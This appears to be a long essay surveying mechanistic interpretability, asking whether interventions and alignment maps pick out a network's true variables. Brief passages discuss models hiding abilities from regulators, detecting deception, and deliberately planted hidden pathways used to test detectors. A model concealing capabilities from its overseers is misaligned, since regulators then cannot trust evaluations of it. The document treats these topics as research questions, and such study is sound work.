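Their example of a harmful change is essentially the move from M to M*, after which setting one of the original variables is no longer an ordinary intervention on a single variable. So if we know that B1 and B2 belong to separate blocks, we can conclude that M* is not a harmless redescription of M. If they belong to the same block, the theorem allows both descriptions. The theorem takes the division into blocks as given and provides no method for finding it.

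These results give someone who wants privileged variables a clear standard. Under the stated assumptions, different methods must agree on the variables except for harmless differences. But the assumptions usually concern the variables that generated the data, which may not be the ones a network uses. In the Othello example, the colours of the discs describe the game well, but the network represented the board by ownership. Zaghw and colleagues likewise don't assume that the factors behind the activations are the same as the concepts in the simpler model.

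The equality task shows how much depends on these assumptions. B1 and B2 are independent across its sixteen inputs, and so are D1 and D2, so someone could have generated the same inputs by choosing either pair first and then picking objects that fit. To prefer one pair, we need to know how the examples were produced or changed. A record of which variable changed in each pair of examples would be enough to choose between them, without assuming, as a follower of Lewis might, that the true generating variables must be natural. But no such record exists for most of the text used to train language models.

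## The view that the investigator's purposes fix the variables

Identifiability theorems recover variables only under assumptions about how the data arose, and someone has to choose those assumptions. A more sceptical view holds that every method depends on such choices, that no single set of variables is correct, and that choosing one is a judgement people make before causal analysis begins.

### A choice that comes before the analysis

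To draw a causal graph or estimate an effect, we need variables that we can define and change separately. We can use mathematics to work out what follows from a choice of variables, but not to make the choice or check it. The choice also limits which hypotheses we can consider. Someone who measures only total cholesterol can't state the hypothesis that LDL and HDL have opposite effects.

Suppose a researcher reports that an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, makes a language model truthful. We need to know what counts as changing the model's truthfulness, and how truthfulness differs from, say, caution. People who study a model's written reasoning have a similar choice, since they could treat each token, sentence or step as a variable.

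Automatic methods still depend on this judgement, because someone has to choose the input and a constraint, such as independence or sparsity. Researchers usually decide whether the constraint is reasonable by looking at the results in cases they already understand. Allowing only rotations as alignment maps is the same kind of judgement.

The statistician David Freedman made a related point in 1991 about John Snow's investigation of cholera in 1854. Snow went door to door to find out which company supplied each household with water. Freedman argued that no amount of statistical sophistication could replace such work.

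For language models, the equivalent would be to define each variable in ordinary language and then check the definition against examples. For example, "helpfulness" and "helpfulness that doesn't increase the provider's legal liability" are different variables. A language model can label which texts have the property, but people should check a sample of the labels and of the interventions by hand. Researchers should also publish the definitions and the labelling procedure, not just their code, so that anyone who disagrees with a definition can check a hundred examples and propose a better one.

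This is good practice, but it only shows that a variable records what its name suggests. Human judges would agree about whether two faces match (B2) and whether two pairs show the same relation (D2). Their agreement wouldn't tell us which of the two a network uses. The argument also doesn't show that every choice of variables is equally good. Casini and colleagues find that standard causal inference methods can give wrong results when variables are ill-defined.

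*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defends a milder version of the view. It criticises the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. A biologist may treat the firing of a neuron as a simple event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description is more real. Similarly, if a larger sparse autoencoder splits a smaller one's feature into several, neither autoencoder need be wrong. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect different decompositions to suit different tasks, such as controlling a model's outputs and detecting deception. These tasks are much narrower than the general aim of causal explanation on which Woodward bases his criteria.

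### Counting the explanations of small networks

If many explanations pass the usual tests, something other than the tests must determine which one a researcher reports. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues counted how many pass, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

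Researchers have compared two strategies for explaining a network. One is to look first for a circuit, meaning here a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then interpret its neurons. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match its variables, as in distributed alignment search.

With the first strategy, they found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. They then tried to describe each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, acting on the neurons before it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent descriptions each, or 45,543 in total. (A diagram in the paper gives 25 instead, without explaining the difference.) With the second strategy, they tested only two algorithms. Both could be matched to neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, in 159 ways altogether.

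In another XOR network, they tested all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain length, and four matched. We could reasonably count these as two algorithms, because they form two pairs, and the formulas within each pair differ only in whether a variable records a condition or its opposite. One pair computes XOR from whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. The other pair adds a redundant check that at least one input is 1.

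Even so, as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation with the first strategy, and fewer than 2 per cent did with the second. Preferring the sparsest explanation did not narrow the choice to one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

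Méloux and colleagues couldn't search large networks in this way, but they trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Whether the explanations contradict each other

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same aim and strategy but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places in the network. The predictions of two such explanations need not conflict for any experiment. If two algorithms both have an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, each correctly predicts the result of every intervention in its own test, so their predictions agree for any intervention that both tests include.

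The explanations from the first strategy can contradict each other, because the researchers checked them only against activations that ordinary inputs produce. For example, two of the descriptions they list for a single circuit differ only in the output neuron. In both, one neuron in the second hidden layer, P, is 0 if exactly one input is 1, and another, Q, is 0 if both inputs are 1. Otherwise P and Q are 1. But the output is "not P" in one description and "Q and not P" in the other.

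| Run | P | Q | Output if "not P" | Output if "Q and not P" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1, 1, with P from 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No ordinary input makes P and Q both 0, so both descriptions pass. The interchange intervention in the last row would refute at least one of them. Some of the non-uniqueness that Méloux and colleagues found therefore comes from weak testing, and further experiments could remove it.

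In larger models, different circuits can also be different selections from the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using tokens grouped by how common they were in the training data. The circuits for common and rare tokens contained different connections, but connections found with one frequency group also worked with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the groups achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a difference in small transformers that used separate components for two rules, so the failure to find separate mechanisms in the Pythia models is fairly convincing.

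In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found that different groups of neurons can each be enough to change a model's answer. In one example, a model has to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before it can answer a further question with "Scar". When Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question about the main character, the model often answered "Simba" instead. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Among the questions where the full group changed the model's preferred answer, two non-overlapping subsets could each do so in 3 of 10 cases for a Qwen model, 7 of 10 for a Llama model and 7 of 8 for a Gemma model. Two researchers who each called a different one of these subsets sufficient would not contradict each other unless each claimed to have found the only neurons that could change the answer.

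In a separate experiment with questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent. Replacing their activations with the same neurons' activations from other questions had almost no effect. The neurons' values hardly varied between questions, so the model seems to need their usual level of activity, but nothing suggests that they hold information about a particular city. Whether these neurons matter depends on which change we ask about, but both results are facts about the model.

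### The realist reply

A realist can therefore accept that purposes select the question, but insist that the network settles the answer. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out when experiments can establish an answer. For a given claim about a network, they consider every possible mechanism that would make the claim false. They define D* as the information that an average trial provides for telling the actual network apart from the closest of these, when the experimenter divides the trials as well as possible. If D* is 0, no number of trials can establish the claim. If it is positive, a test that is sure to confirm the claim, and that would wrongly confirm a false one with probability at most α, needs on average at least

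ln(1/α) / D*

trials. With an α of 0.05 and a D* of 0.01, for example, this comes to about 300 trials.

The team applied this theory to seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before running the experiments, they recorded each claim and the resources they predicted it would require. They certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits. A typical claim is that some set of at most three attention heads carries the information needed for a task, meaning that interchange interventions on those heads succeed at a rate above a chosen threshold.

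The result depends on the threshold. He and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differ from one another only in their random starting weights. On indirect object identification, GPT-2 small needed three heads, while the other five each needed two, and only one pair was enough in each. When the threshold was raised to 95 per cent, some of the five needed three. Raising the threshold changes the question, but each version of the question has a definite answer, and sometimes a unique one.

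This strongly supports realism about questions that already specify the components, but it is weaker support for the claim that the network determines the right components, because He and colleagues chose attention heads before they began. A pragmatist like Williams could accept all 220 results. The remaining disagreement is whether the network makes one set of variables better than the rest for every purpose, and Theorem 1 implies that we can't show this with interventions alone if we allow any alignment map.

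### Asking which interpretations are equivalent

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose asking whether two networks share an interpretation instead of looking for a single correct interpretation of one network. They think we can answer this without knowing what the shared interpretation is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

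Their test, called Congruity, first makes a variant of each network by changing parts that don't contribute to the task, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then checks whether the first network's activations are closer to those of its variant or to those of the second network. Closeness means how well a linear function can turn one set of activations into the other. The test repeats this for the second network. If the two networks share an interpretation, each network's variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

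Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They wrote six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same procedure scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting procedures, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. On indirect object identification, the average was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply what they learn to one many times larger.

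However, the method still requires a choice of variables. Sun and Toneva define equivalence relative to a level of abstraction and a class of alignment maps. By their principle, M and M* are equivalent if we allow every alignment map, since any device that implements one then implements the other. If each variable must have its own group of neurons, a device wired like M might not implement M*, so the two are no longer equivalent. Sun and Toneva also made variants of the language models using circuits that other researchers had found, so an error in those circuits could affect the comparison.

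### What this costs when safety depends on the explanation

Someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour may not mind that several explanations work. Having several matters more when a developer offers one as evidence to someone else. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would submit compatible accounts.

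Mahale varied seven choices in finding a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, such as how to disable a component and how to score the result, using only options from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement about which layers contribute most to the task and how widely the computation is spread. Two analyses chosen at random gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. In the most common statement, at 41.1 per cent, the early layers contributed most, and in the next, at 28.5 per cent, the late layers did.

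The two statements that Mahale considers contradictory describe circuits of different sizes, the first large and the second small, so the analysts would partly be answering different questions. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and asked only whether the early, middle or late layers dominated, 27 per cent of pairs still disagreed. The circuits also didn't look like interchangeable selections from one mechanism, as in the study by Makou and colleagues, because knowing which examples one circuit got right barely helped predict which ones another would. Mahale's study covers one small model and one task, so the figures may not apply to the systems that regulators care about.

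Mahale proposes that developers state which analytic choices a competent analyst could defend, publish the rule that turns circuits into claims, and report how many of the resulting analyses support the claim they submit. Even the study's most lenient standard, 80 per cent agreement, would have excluded every version of the statement. A regulator wouldn't have to decide which analysis was correct, but would still have to check that the developer hadn't left out reasonable alternatives.

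Some safety questions also depend on purposes that experiments cannot determine. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that withhold information. The first hides dangerous abilities from regulators, the second protects the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a diagnosis from people who report chest pain and sends them to emergency care instead. An analyst who uses one variable for "withholds information" might classify all three as deceptive, although only the first is a good candidate for removal.

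Non-uniqueness causes the most trouble when the safety claim is negative. One example is enough to show that a small set of heads can carry an answer, even if other sets would also work. But a researcher who claims that a model has no mechanism for hiding its abilities has to rule out every place where one could be. A thorough search of individual attention heads would not rule out a mechanism spread across many components, so the choice of variables can determine whether the model passes.

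## Whether linear maps and realistic interventions keep out spurious variables

Two practical rules might exclude contrived variables without a theory of natural properties. One is to allow only linear alignment maps, which blocks the construction in Theorem 1. The other is to trust an intervention only if it leaves the network in a state that ordinary inputs also produce. The earlier interchange intervention on B1 in the hand-built equality network satisfies both rules, because it gives the same activations as the ordinary input (0,1,1,0).

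Both rules exclude many spurious variables, but some spurious variables satisfy both.

### An idle neuron and a silent one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a linear method can find a variable in activations the network doesn't use. Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden activations, (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h2 + h3. The output always equals x, which the network gets from h3. h1 also equals x but has no effect on the output, while h2 is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

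Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and patches in activations from a run on the input 3 ("patching" is another name for an interchange intervention). Patching along a direction replaces only the part of the activations that lies along it. Patching along (1,1,0) raises h1 + h2 from 1 to 3 by adding 1 to each of h1 and h2.

| What the researcher patches | h1, h2, h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
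| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h1 | 3, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 1, 0, 3 | 3 |
| The direction (1,1,0) | 2, 1, 1 | 3 |

The last two patches give the same output for any pair of inputs, so both have perfect interchange intervention accuracy. But the last one works only because it uses the difference in h1, which the output ignores, to push h2 to a value it never has on an ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues call h1 causally disconnected and h2 dormant, and call the apparent variable an interpretability illusion.

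They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. Earlier work had traced how attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the name to avoid came first or second, and how later heads use this record to select which of the two names to repeat. The block of neurons in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing. Yet distributed alignment search found a single direction in that block that appeared to carry that name's position. Because such a block has more neurons than outputs, many combinations of its neurons are causally disconnected and could play the part of h1.

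The same method also found a direction for name position in the residual stream, between the heads that write this information and the heads that read it. Further experiments on the mechanism supported the claim that the model uses this direction. Distributed alignment search can therefore find a variable that the model uses, but a researcher needs evidence besides the effect on the output to confirm that the model uses it.

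Their other case is factual recall, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in". Patching one direction in a block of neurons has roughly the same effect as a simple edit to the block's weights. This may explain Hase and colleagues' earlier finding that researchers can successfully edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it. The edit could activate a dormant pathway instead of changing a stored fact.

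To check a suspect direction, Makelov and colleagues split it into a part that the block's output weights map to zero and a remainder, then patch along the remainder alone. If the effect disappears, it depended on the part mapped to zero. If the effect persists, that is evidence against an illusion.

### Whether using ignored directions is a fault

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. In Sutter and colleagues' summary, the reply argues that a faithful representation may lie partly in directions that don't affect later layers, so using such directions isn't a fault in itself. One layer may store a variable along one direction while the next reads it along another.

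For example, a network with input x might have hidden activations (h1, h2) = (x, x) and output h1. Its activations vary along the direction (1,1), whose h2 component doesn't affect the output. Patching along this direction from input 3 into input 1 still gives (3,3), the same activations that input 3 produces. The test that Makelov and colleagues proposed handles this case correctly, because patching h1 alone also changes the output to 3. The reply is therefore a defense of directions with a component that doesn't affect the output, but not obviously of directions whose whole effect under patching depends on such a component.

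The original toy network is harder to judge than it looks, because the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" depend on the axes. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. We can describe the hidden layer with three other coordinates, also at right angles to one another:

P = h1 + h2
Q = h1 − h2 + 2h3
R = h1 − h2 − h3

On every ordinary run, P is x, Q is 3x and R is 0, and the output is P − R. In these variables, P carries the signal, Q is disconnected and R is dormant. Patching along (1,1,0) changes P from 1 to 3 and leaves Q and R unchanged. Patching h3, which seemed to be the legitimate intervention, changes R from 0 to −2 and so activates a dormant variable. As with green and grue, each description looks contrived if we start from the other.

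Researchers can't choose between the two descriptions by allowing only linear maps, because a rotation, which is linear, converts one into the other. Makelov and colleagues think real models differ because a similar redescription would have to mix activations from separate components, such as a block's neurons and the residual stream. Their argument therefore relies on the architecture to determine which axes are privileged.

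They also consider a more charitable description of the suspect direction, in which the patch changes only one of two real variables that cancel each other out on ordinary runs. In the toy network, these variables would be h1 + h2 and h1 − h2, which both equal x on ordinary runs and whose difference is 2h2. This is possible in principle, but their results suggest that nearly every block of neurons between two communicating components contains such a pair, and they find it implausible that so many cancelling pairs are real.

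### Harmless and pernicious departures

The second rule would exclude the patched state (2,1,1) because it never occurs on an ordinary run. But ordinary research methods also break this rule. Grant and colleagues showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching, distributed alignment search and sparse autoencoders all commonly produce activations outside a network's normal distribution.

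They distinguished harmless departures from pernicious ones. Setting h1 to 3 while h3 stays at 1 is harmless, because the network never uses h1. Moving h2 from 0 to 1 is pernicious, because it produces the expected answer through a normally inactive pathway. The distinction depends on what the researcher claims. Using h2 is a mistake for someone who claims to have found how the network gets its answer, but not for someone who claims only to be able to control the output, which is all that Geiger, Harding and Icard require for implementation.

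Grant and colleagues left open how to tell the two apart in practice. Nobody knows which interventions on a real model succeed for the wrong reason, so a detector can't be tested against known cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created such cases by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" in one task, and between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" in the other.

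A planted unit depends on one direction in a later layer and stays at zero unless the activation along that direction exceeds anything the test prompts produce. For example, if the prompts reach at most 4, the unit might switch on at 4.2. Adding the unit doesn't change the models' decisions on the prompts, but an intervention that pushes the activation to 5 turns the unit on and may change the answer. Some of these pathways drive new or existing neurons outside their normal range. Others spread the change over 128 existing neurons and keep each within its normal range, so only the combination is abnormal.

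This gives a definite test of any successful intervention. Liu and Chen repeated each successful intervention with the planted pathways switched off. If the answer still flipped, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism. They ran about 1.4 million interventions.

Liu and Chen compared several ways of finding these cases without knowing where the pathways were. Earlier methods measure how far the patched activations are from normal ones at the point of intervention. Their own method forces each neuron after that point back into the range it covers on ordinary runs that end in the same answer, then measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. A variant first pulls each layer's activations towards combinations typical of such runs.

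The table gives the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine success. Guessing would score 0.5. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks, and the first row covers two common distance measures.

| Method | Some neurons leave their range | Every neuron stays in its range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from normal activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
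| Range test | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Range test with typical combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from normal activations was often worse than guessing at identifying genuine successes, because wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to normal. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change alter the answer, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger one. A rule that kept only interventions near normal activations could therefore discard genuine successes and retain wrong-mechanism ones.

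The range test did much better on pathways that moved neurons out of their range, but it checks for exactly that, and Liu and Chen treat the result as a sanity check. The second column, which covers pathways that kept every neuron in range, is more informative. No method worked reliably on these pathways across the models and tasks, and on the pronoun task in the largest model, none was reliably better than guessing.

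Training worsens the problem because distributed alignment search finds hidden pathways when they are easier to use than the model's own mechanism. On the pronoun task, in models with pathways that pushed neurons out of range, those pathways supplied more than half of the preference for the new answer in 81 to 100 per cent of successful interventions. On verb agreement, where the natural signal is strong, they did so in at most 7 per cent of successes in GPT-2 small but 46 to 47 per cent in Pythia 6.9B.

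Liu and Chen tried to prevent this in GPT-2 small by penalising unusual activity in later layers during the search. On the pronoun task, the share of successes dominated by out-of-range pathways fell from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. The penalty helped much less when they also kept the search from using the directions that held the genuine signal. The search then succeeded less often, but at least 92 per cent of its successes still relied on the planted pathways.

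The results for unmodified models were more reassuring. With standard interventions, at most 0.8 per cent of successes in any model and task relied heavily on out-of-range activity. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that excluded both the direction found by an ordinary search and the most variable component of the activations. In that search, 49 of the 154 successes on verb agreement looked suspicious. Liu and Chen call these only candidates because they cannot confirm them without planted pathways.

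In their control experiment on models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 per cent of successes that came through the wrong mechanism when neurons left their range, but at most 2.6 per cent when they didn't. The low figures for unmodified models are therefore good evidence that standard interventions rarely work by pushing individual neurons out of range, but almost no evidence about whether they work by creating abnormal combinations of normal values.

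### How a parasite feature works

Liu and Chen deliberately inserted their in-range pathways, but Sutter and colleagues argue in *Parasite Features* that a trained model may already contain everything needed for a similar effect. A linear map can combine a direction that separates inputs by one feature with an unrelated direction that steers the output, creating a variable they call a parasite feature.

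Their thought experiment starts with a model that makes English verbs agree with their subjects. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections. If this neuron holds 2 for feminine subjects and −2 for masculine ones, and a separate direction that controls the verb holds 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, then "the woman" is (2,−1), "the man" is (−2,−1) and "the women" is (2,1).

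Consider an absurd algorithm that gives every masculine subject a singular verb and every feminine subject a plural one. To test it, a researcher patches along the diagonal (1,1) from "the woman" into "the man". This adds 2 to both coordinates, giving (0,1), and the verb changes to "are". Patching from "the man" into "the woman" subtracts 2 from both, giving (0,−3), and the verb stays singular. Both results match the algorithm, even though the gender neuron affects nothing.

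A rotation has to read the difference between two runs along the same direction in which it writes the change. Other linear maps can read along one direction and write along another. If r is the direction for reading and w the direction for writing, the patched activations are

base + [r · (source − base)] w.

The map must satisfy r · w = 1, where r is the direction it reads and w is the direction it writes along. For a rotation, w equals r. Suppose a researcher reads only gender, with r = (1,0), but writes along w = (1, ½). Patching "the woman" into "the man" then adds 4 to gender and 2 to number, giving (2,1), the activations for "the women".

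The coordinates behind this map are gender, G, and the combination N − G/2, where N is number. The researcher sets G, which is the inert neuron. Setting G does nothing if N stays fixed, but it changes the verb if N − G/2 stays fixed. The same difference separated B1 from D1. A parasite feature can therefore use an ordinary variable, rather than a strange one like Y1, and pair it with the wrong second coordinate.

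### Definitions and conditions

Sutter and colleagues treat a feature as a variable in a causal model, with an input side that determines its value and an output side that determines its effect. A discriminative direction corresponds to the input side. Activations along this direction are above some positive threshold for every input with the feature and below the matching negative threshold for every input without it. A steering direction corresponds to the output side. The network answers as though the feature were present when the activation along this direction is above a positive threshold, and as though it were absent when the activation is below the negative one.

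Their theorem says that an invertible linear map can join two such directions if they don't lie along the same line and

gap / spread > (max + s) / 2d.

Here d is the threshold for separating inputs and s the threshold for steering. "Gap" is the smallest distance between any activation and a steering threshold, "max" is the largest value along the steering direction, and "spread" is the largest difference along the separating direction between inputs that share the feature. Suppose feminine subjects in our example range from 1.9 to 2.1 and masculine ones from −2.1 to −1.9, with d at 1.8 and s at 0.1. The left side is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and the right side is 1.1/3.6, or about 0.31, so the condition holds easily.

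Rotations need stricter conditions, because they can't amplify a small difference. If the gender neuron held only 0.5 and −0.5, the diagonal patch would raise number from −1 to −0.5, and the verb would stay singular. Another linear map could multiply the difference until it was large enough. For a rotation, d must exceed max + s, and activations for inputs that share the feature must also stay close together along both directions. (The paper's proof uses the difference between the two directions, which moves the output the wrong way under its own definitions. Their sum gives the intended result.)

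The theorem also has to cover cases in which the base and the source share the feature. In these cases, the proof requires the patch to leave the output unchanged, and the team trained its maps on such pairs to do the same. Patching one feminine subject into another should therefore leave the verb singular. But the absurd algorithm predicts a plural verb for every feminine subject, so a patch that succeeds by the paper's standard doesn't match the algorithm's prediction.

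Leaving the output alone is enough only if the network already gives the algorithm's answer without intervention. The proof seems to assume this, but it doesn't hold in the agreement example. That example therefore shows that a linear map can make gender control the verb, but not that the model implements the absurd algorithm. Two-digit addition doesn't have this problem, because the model nearly always gives the right sum and the team trained on problems the model solved.

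The definition also requires the two directions to be causally independent in the model's ordinary computation. Sutter and colleagues leave this notion informal but offer two conditions that they think are generally enough for it. First, the directions should track conceptually distinct and causally unrelated features of the data, such as gender and number, which a competent model should process separately. Second, moving an activation along the separating direction should not change where the boundary lies along the steering direction.

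The condition on the data works for English grammar because we already know which features affect the verb. It doesn't help someone who doubts that gender and number are the right variables. It also can't establish independence in the addition experiment, since carrying a 1 changes the tens digit.

The condition on the activations looks more objective, and Sutter and colleagues treat right angles between the directions as one sign that it holds. However, angles depend on the basis we use to describe the activations. If we stretched one direction of a residual stream and adjusted the weights that read from it and write to it, the network would compute the same function, apart from complications with normalisation, but directions that had been at right angles might no longer be. Right angles are therefore useful evidence when we have some independent reason to trust the basis.

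### Agreement, addition and film reviews

The researchers tested the idea with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates a model's activations, then applies an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates. The researchers patched one of the two resulting coordinates. They trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences with only singular subjects and tested them on 50 others. In Pythia 1B, these maps made subject gender strongly control the verb across layers, with the largest effect in layer 4. Rotations had some effect but were less consistent.

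The experiment also worked in two other models. The score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which a patch multiplies the odds of the intended kind of verb over the other kind. In Qwen2 1.5B, the best score was 2.83 with the more flexible map and 2.03 with a rotation, so the patches multiplied the odds by about 17 and 8. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation scored slightly higher than the flexible map, 2.53 against 2.46. By comparison, the flexible map scored 4.3 for genuine number agreement in Pythia 1B.

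Sutter and colleagues don't decide whether the rotations in GPT-2 Medium found spurious variables. It is hard to see what else could explain the results, since 2.53 corresponds to multiplying the odds by more than 12 and the subject's gender should not affect the verb. If they did find spurious variables, limiting researchers to rotations only reduces the problem.

To see how the maps worked, the team moved test sentences to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the output changed. For the spurious variable, gender separated the sentences along one diagonal, while the verb changed from singular to plural along the other. For genuine number agreement, each sentence already lay in the region for its own verb. This test shows whether the values that separate inputs on ordinary runs also produce different outputs.

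Nobody would believe the made-up rule about gender, but other researchers had seriously proposed the variable in the addition experiment, which is whether to carry a 1. A person adding 27 + 64 by hand carries a 1 because the units add up to more than 9, but carries nothing when adding 18 + 11. Patching the carry from the second problem into the first should therefore change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B. The slightly more flexible map, trained on 34,400 pairs, found an apparent match, with the best result in layer 20.

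The earlier ablation test had already cast doubt on this match, since removing the two coordinates hardly affected addition. The team then tested whether maps could use the carry to change the answer by other amounts. A carry would not change an answer by 3 or 7, yet the maps worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time for every amount from 1 to 10. The success with 10 therefore gives little reason to think that the model uses a carry. These results don't prove that the model lacks one, and Sutter and colleagues note that a genuine carry could exist in a non-linear form.

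The layer is another reason for doubt. In experiments on months and ordinary addition, Feucht and colleagues found that the same model combined numbers in layer 18. If it also adds two-digit numbers there, a patch in layer 20 acts on a sum the model has already computed, and the model would no longer use a carry.

A last experiment with the same model used sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the overall sentiment. The adjectives should determine the answer, but the team trained a map to treat entertainment as positive and food as negative, so that patching from a sentence about breakfast into one about a concert made "negative" more likely. On words absent from the training set, patches between the two topics raised the probability of the intended label relative to the other by a factor of about 37. Patches within a topic also had some effect, so the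 match to the spurious variable was imperfect. The result still shows that such a variable can generalize to new words, at least within one sentence pattern.

### Why normal activations are not enough

In the toy network that Makelov and colleagues built, the neuron that steers the output is always 0 on ordinary runs. But a parasite feature can also steer the output through a direction that the model uses all the time. In the grammar example, number is either 1 or −1 in every ordinary sentence, so changing −1 to 1 doesn't activate a dormant direction. Sutter and colleagues say that the patched activations may be ones the model produces naturally, "just not from these inputs".

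The range test proposed by Liu and Chen would miss the clearest case. The patch turns "the man" into (2,1), which matches the coordinates of "the women". If the remaining activations for the two sentences are alike, the later neurons behave as they normally do before a plural verb, so forcing them into their normal range changes nothing. The opposite patch gives (−2,−3), which no ordinary sentence produces, so a researcher might detect the parasite there. But this depends on the numbers in the example, and a real parasite might stay within the normal range in both directions.

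In a network without randomness, requiring the patched state to be normal for the particular base input would forbid every intervention that changes anything, because each input has only one normal state.

Another possible check is to compare patching one variable with patching the whole layer, but this would also reject the genuine variable B1. Replacing both coordinates of "the man" with those of "the woman" gives (2,−1), and the verb stays singular. It seems suspicious that patching one variable changes the verb when patching the whole layer doesn't. But in the first example of the equality circuit, carrying over B1 alone changed the answer, and carrying over B2 as well would have changed it back.

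Both cases involve variables that offset each other. In the parasitic description of the grammar example, number is the sum of N − G/2 and G/2. This sum is 0 − 1 for "the man" and −2 + 1 for "the woman". Gender appears to matter, but the other variable cancels its effect in every singular sentence. B1 and B2, however, offset each other only for some pairs of inputs, and B1 makes a visible difference for others. An exact cancellation that never fails is a good reason to be suspicious, as it was with the cancelling pairs in the toy network.

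It is still only a reason for suspicion, because two real influences can cancel, as in the earlier example of a hidden cause. In the thought experiment, the wiring rules out a real influence because the gender neuron has no outgoing connections. In a trained model, researchers would have to trace how earlier layers compute number and check whether gender plays any part. They would need to do this even if interchange intervention accuracy were high, the map were linear and every activation looked normal.

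## Whether prediction on new inputs picks out the right variables

Geiger, Harding and Icard expect variables native to a network to predict its behaviour in new cases. If they are right, a researcher could test each candidate variable on inputs not used to find it, without needing a theory of natural properties. Some spurious variables fail such tests, but others pass, depending on how the new inputs differ from the old ones.

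### New names

Sutter and colleagues note in their limitations that their trained maps also worked on new data, which Theorem 1 doesn't explain. In the indirect object identification task, however, the new sentences reused names from the training set.

In an appendix, they repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model with different names for training and testing. They could no longer match the algorithm to the model with random weights, even with complex maps. In the fully trained model, the flexible map still matched perfectly on the new names, and the match with an orthogonal map was "reasonably high". The main text mentions only that the map fails on new names, which makes the result sound worse for flexible maps than it was.

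The difference between the two models makes sense. The algorithm's only variable records the order in which the names occur, so changing it should have the same effect whatever the names are. A trained model can already repeat a name from the text, so the map only has to change which name it repeats. A random model can't do this, so the map probably has to learn, name by name, which activations make the model output "Juana" or "Kristi", which would not help with names the map wasn't trained on.

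A flexible map's success on the trained model is therefore some evidence that training produced the variable, though it was not evidence of this when the names were shared.

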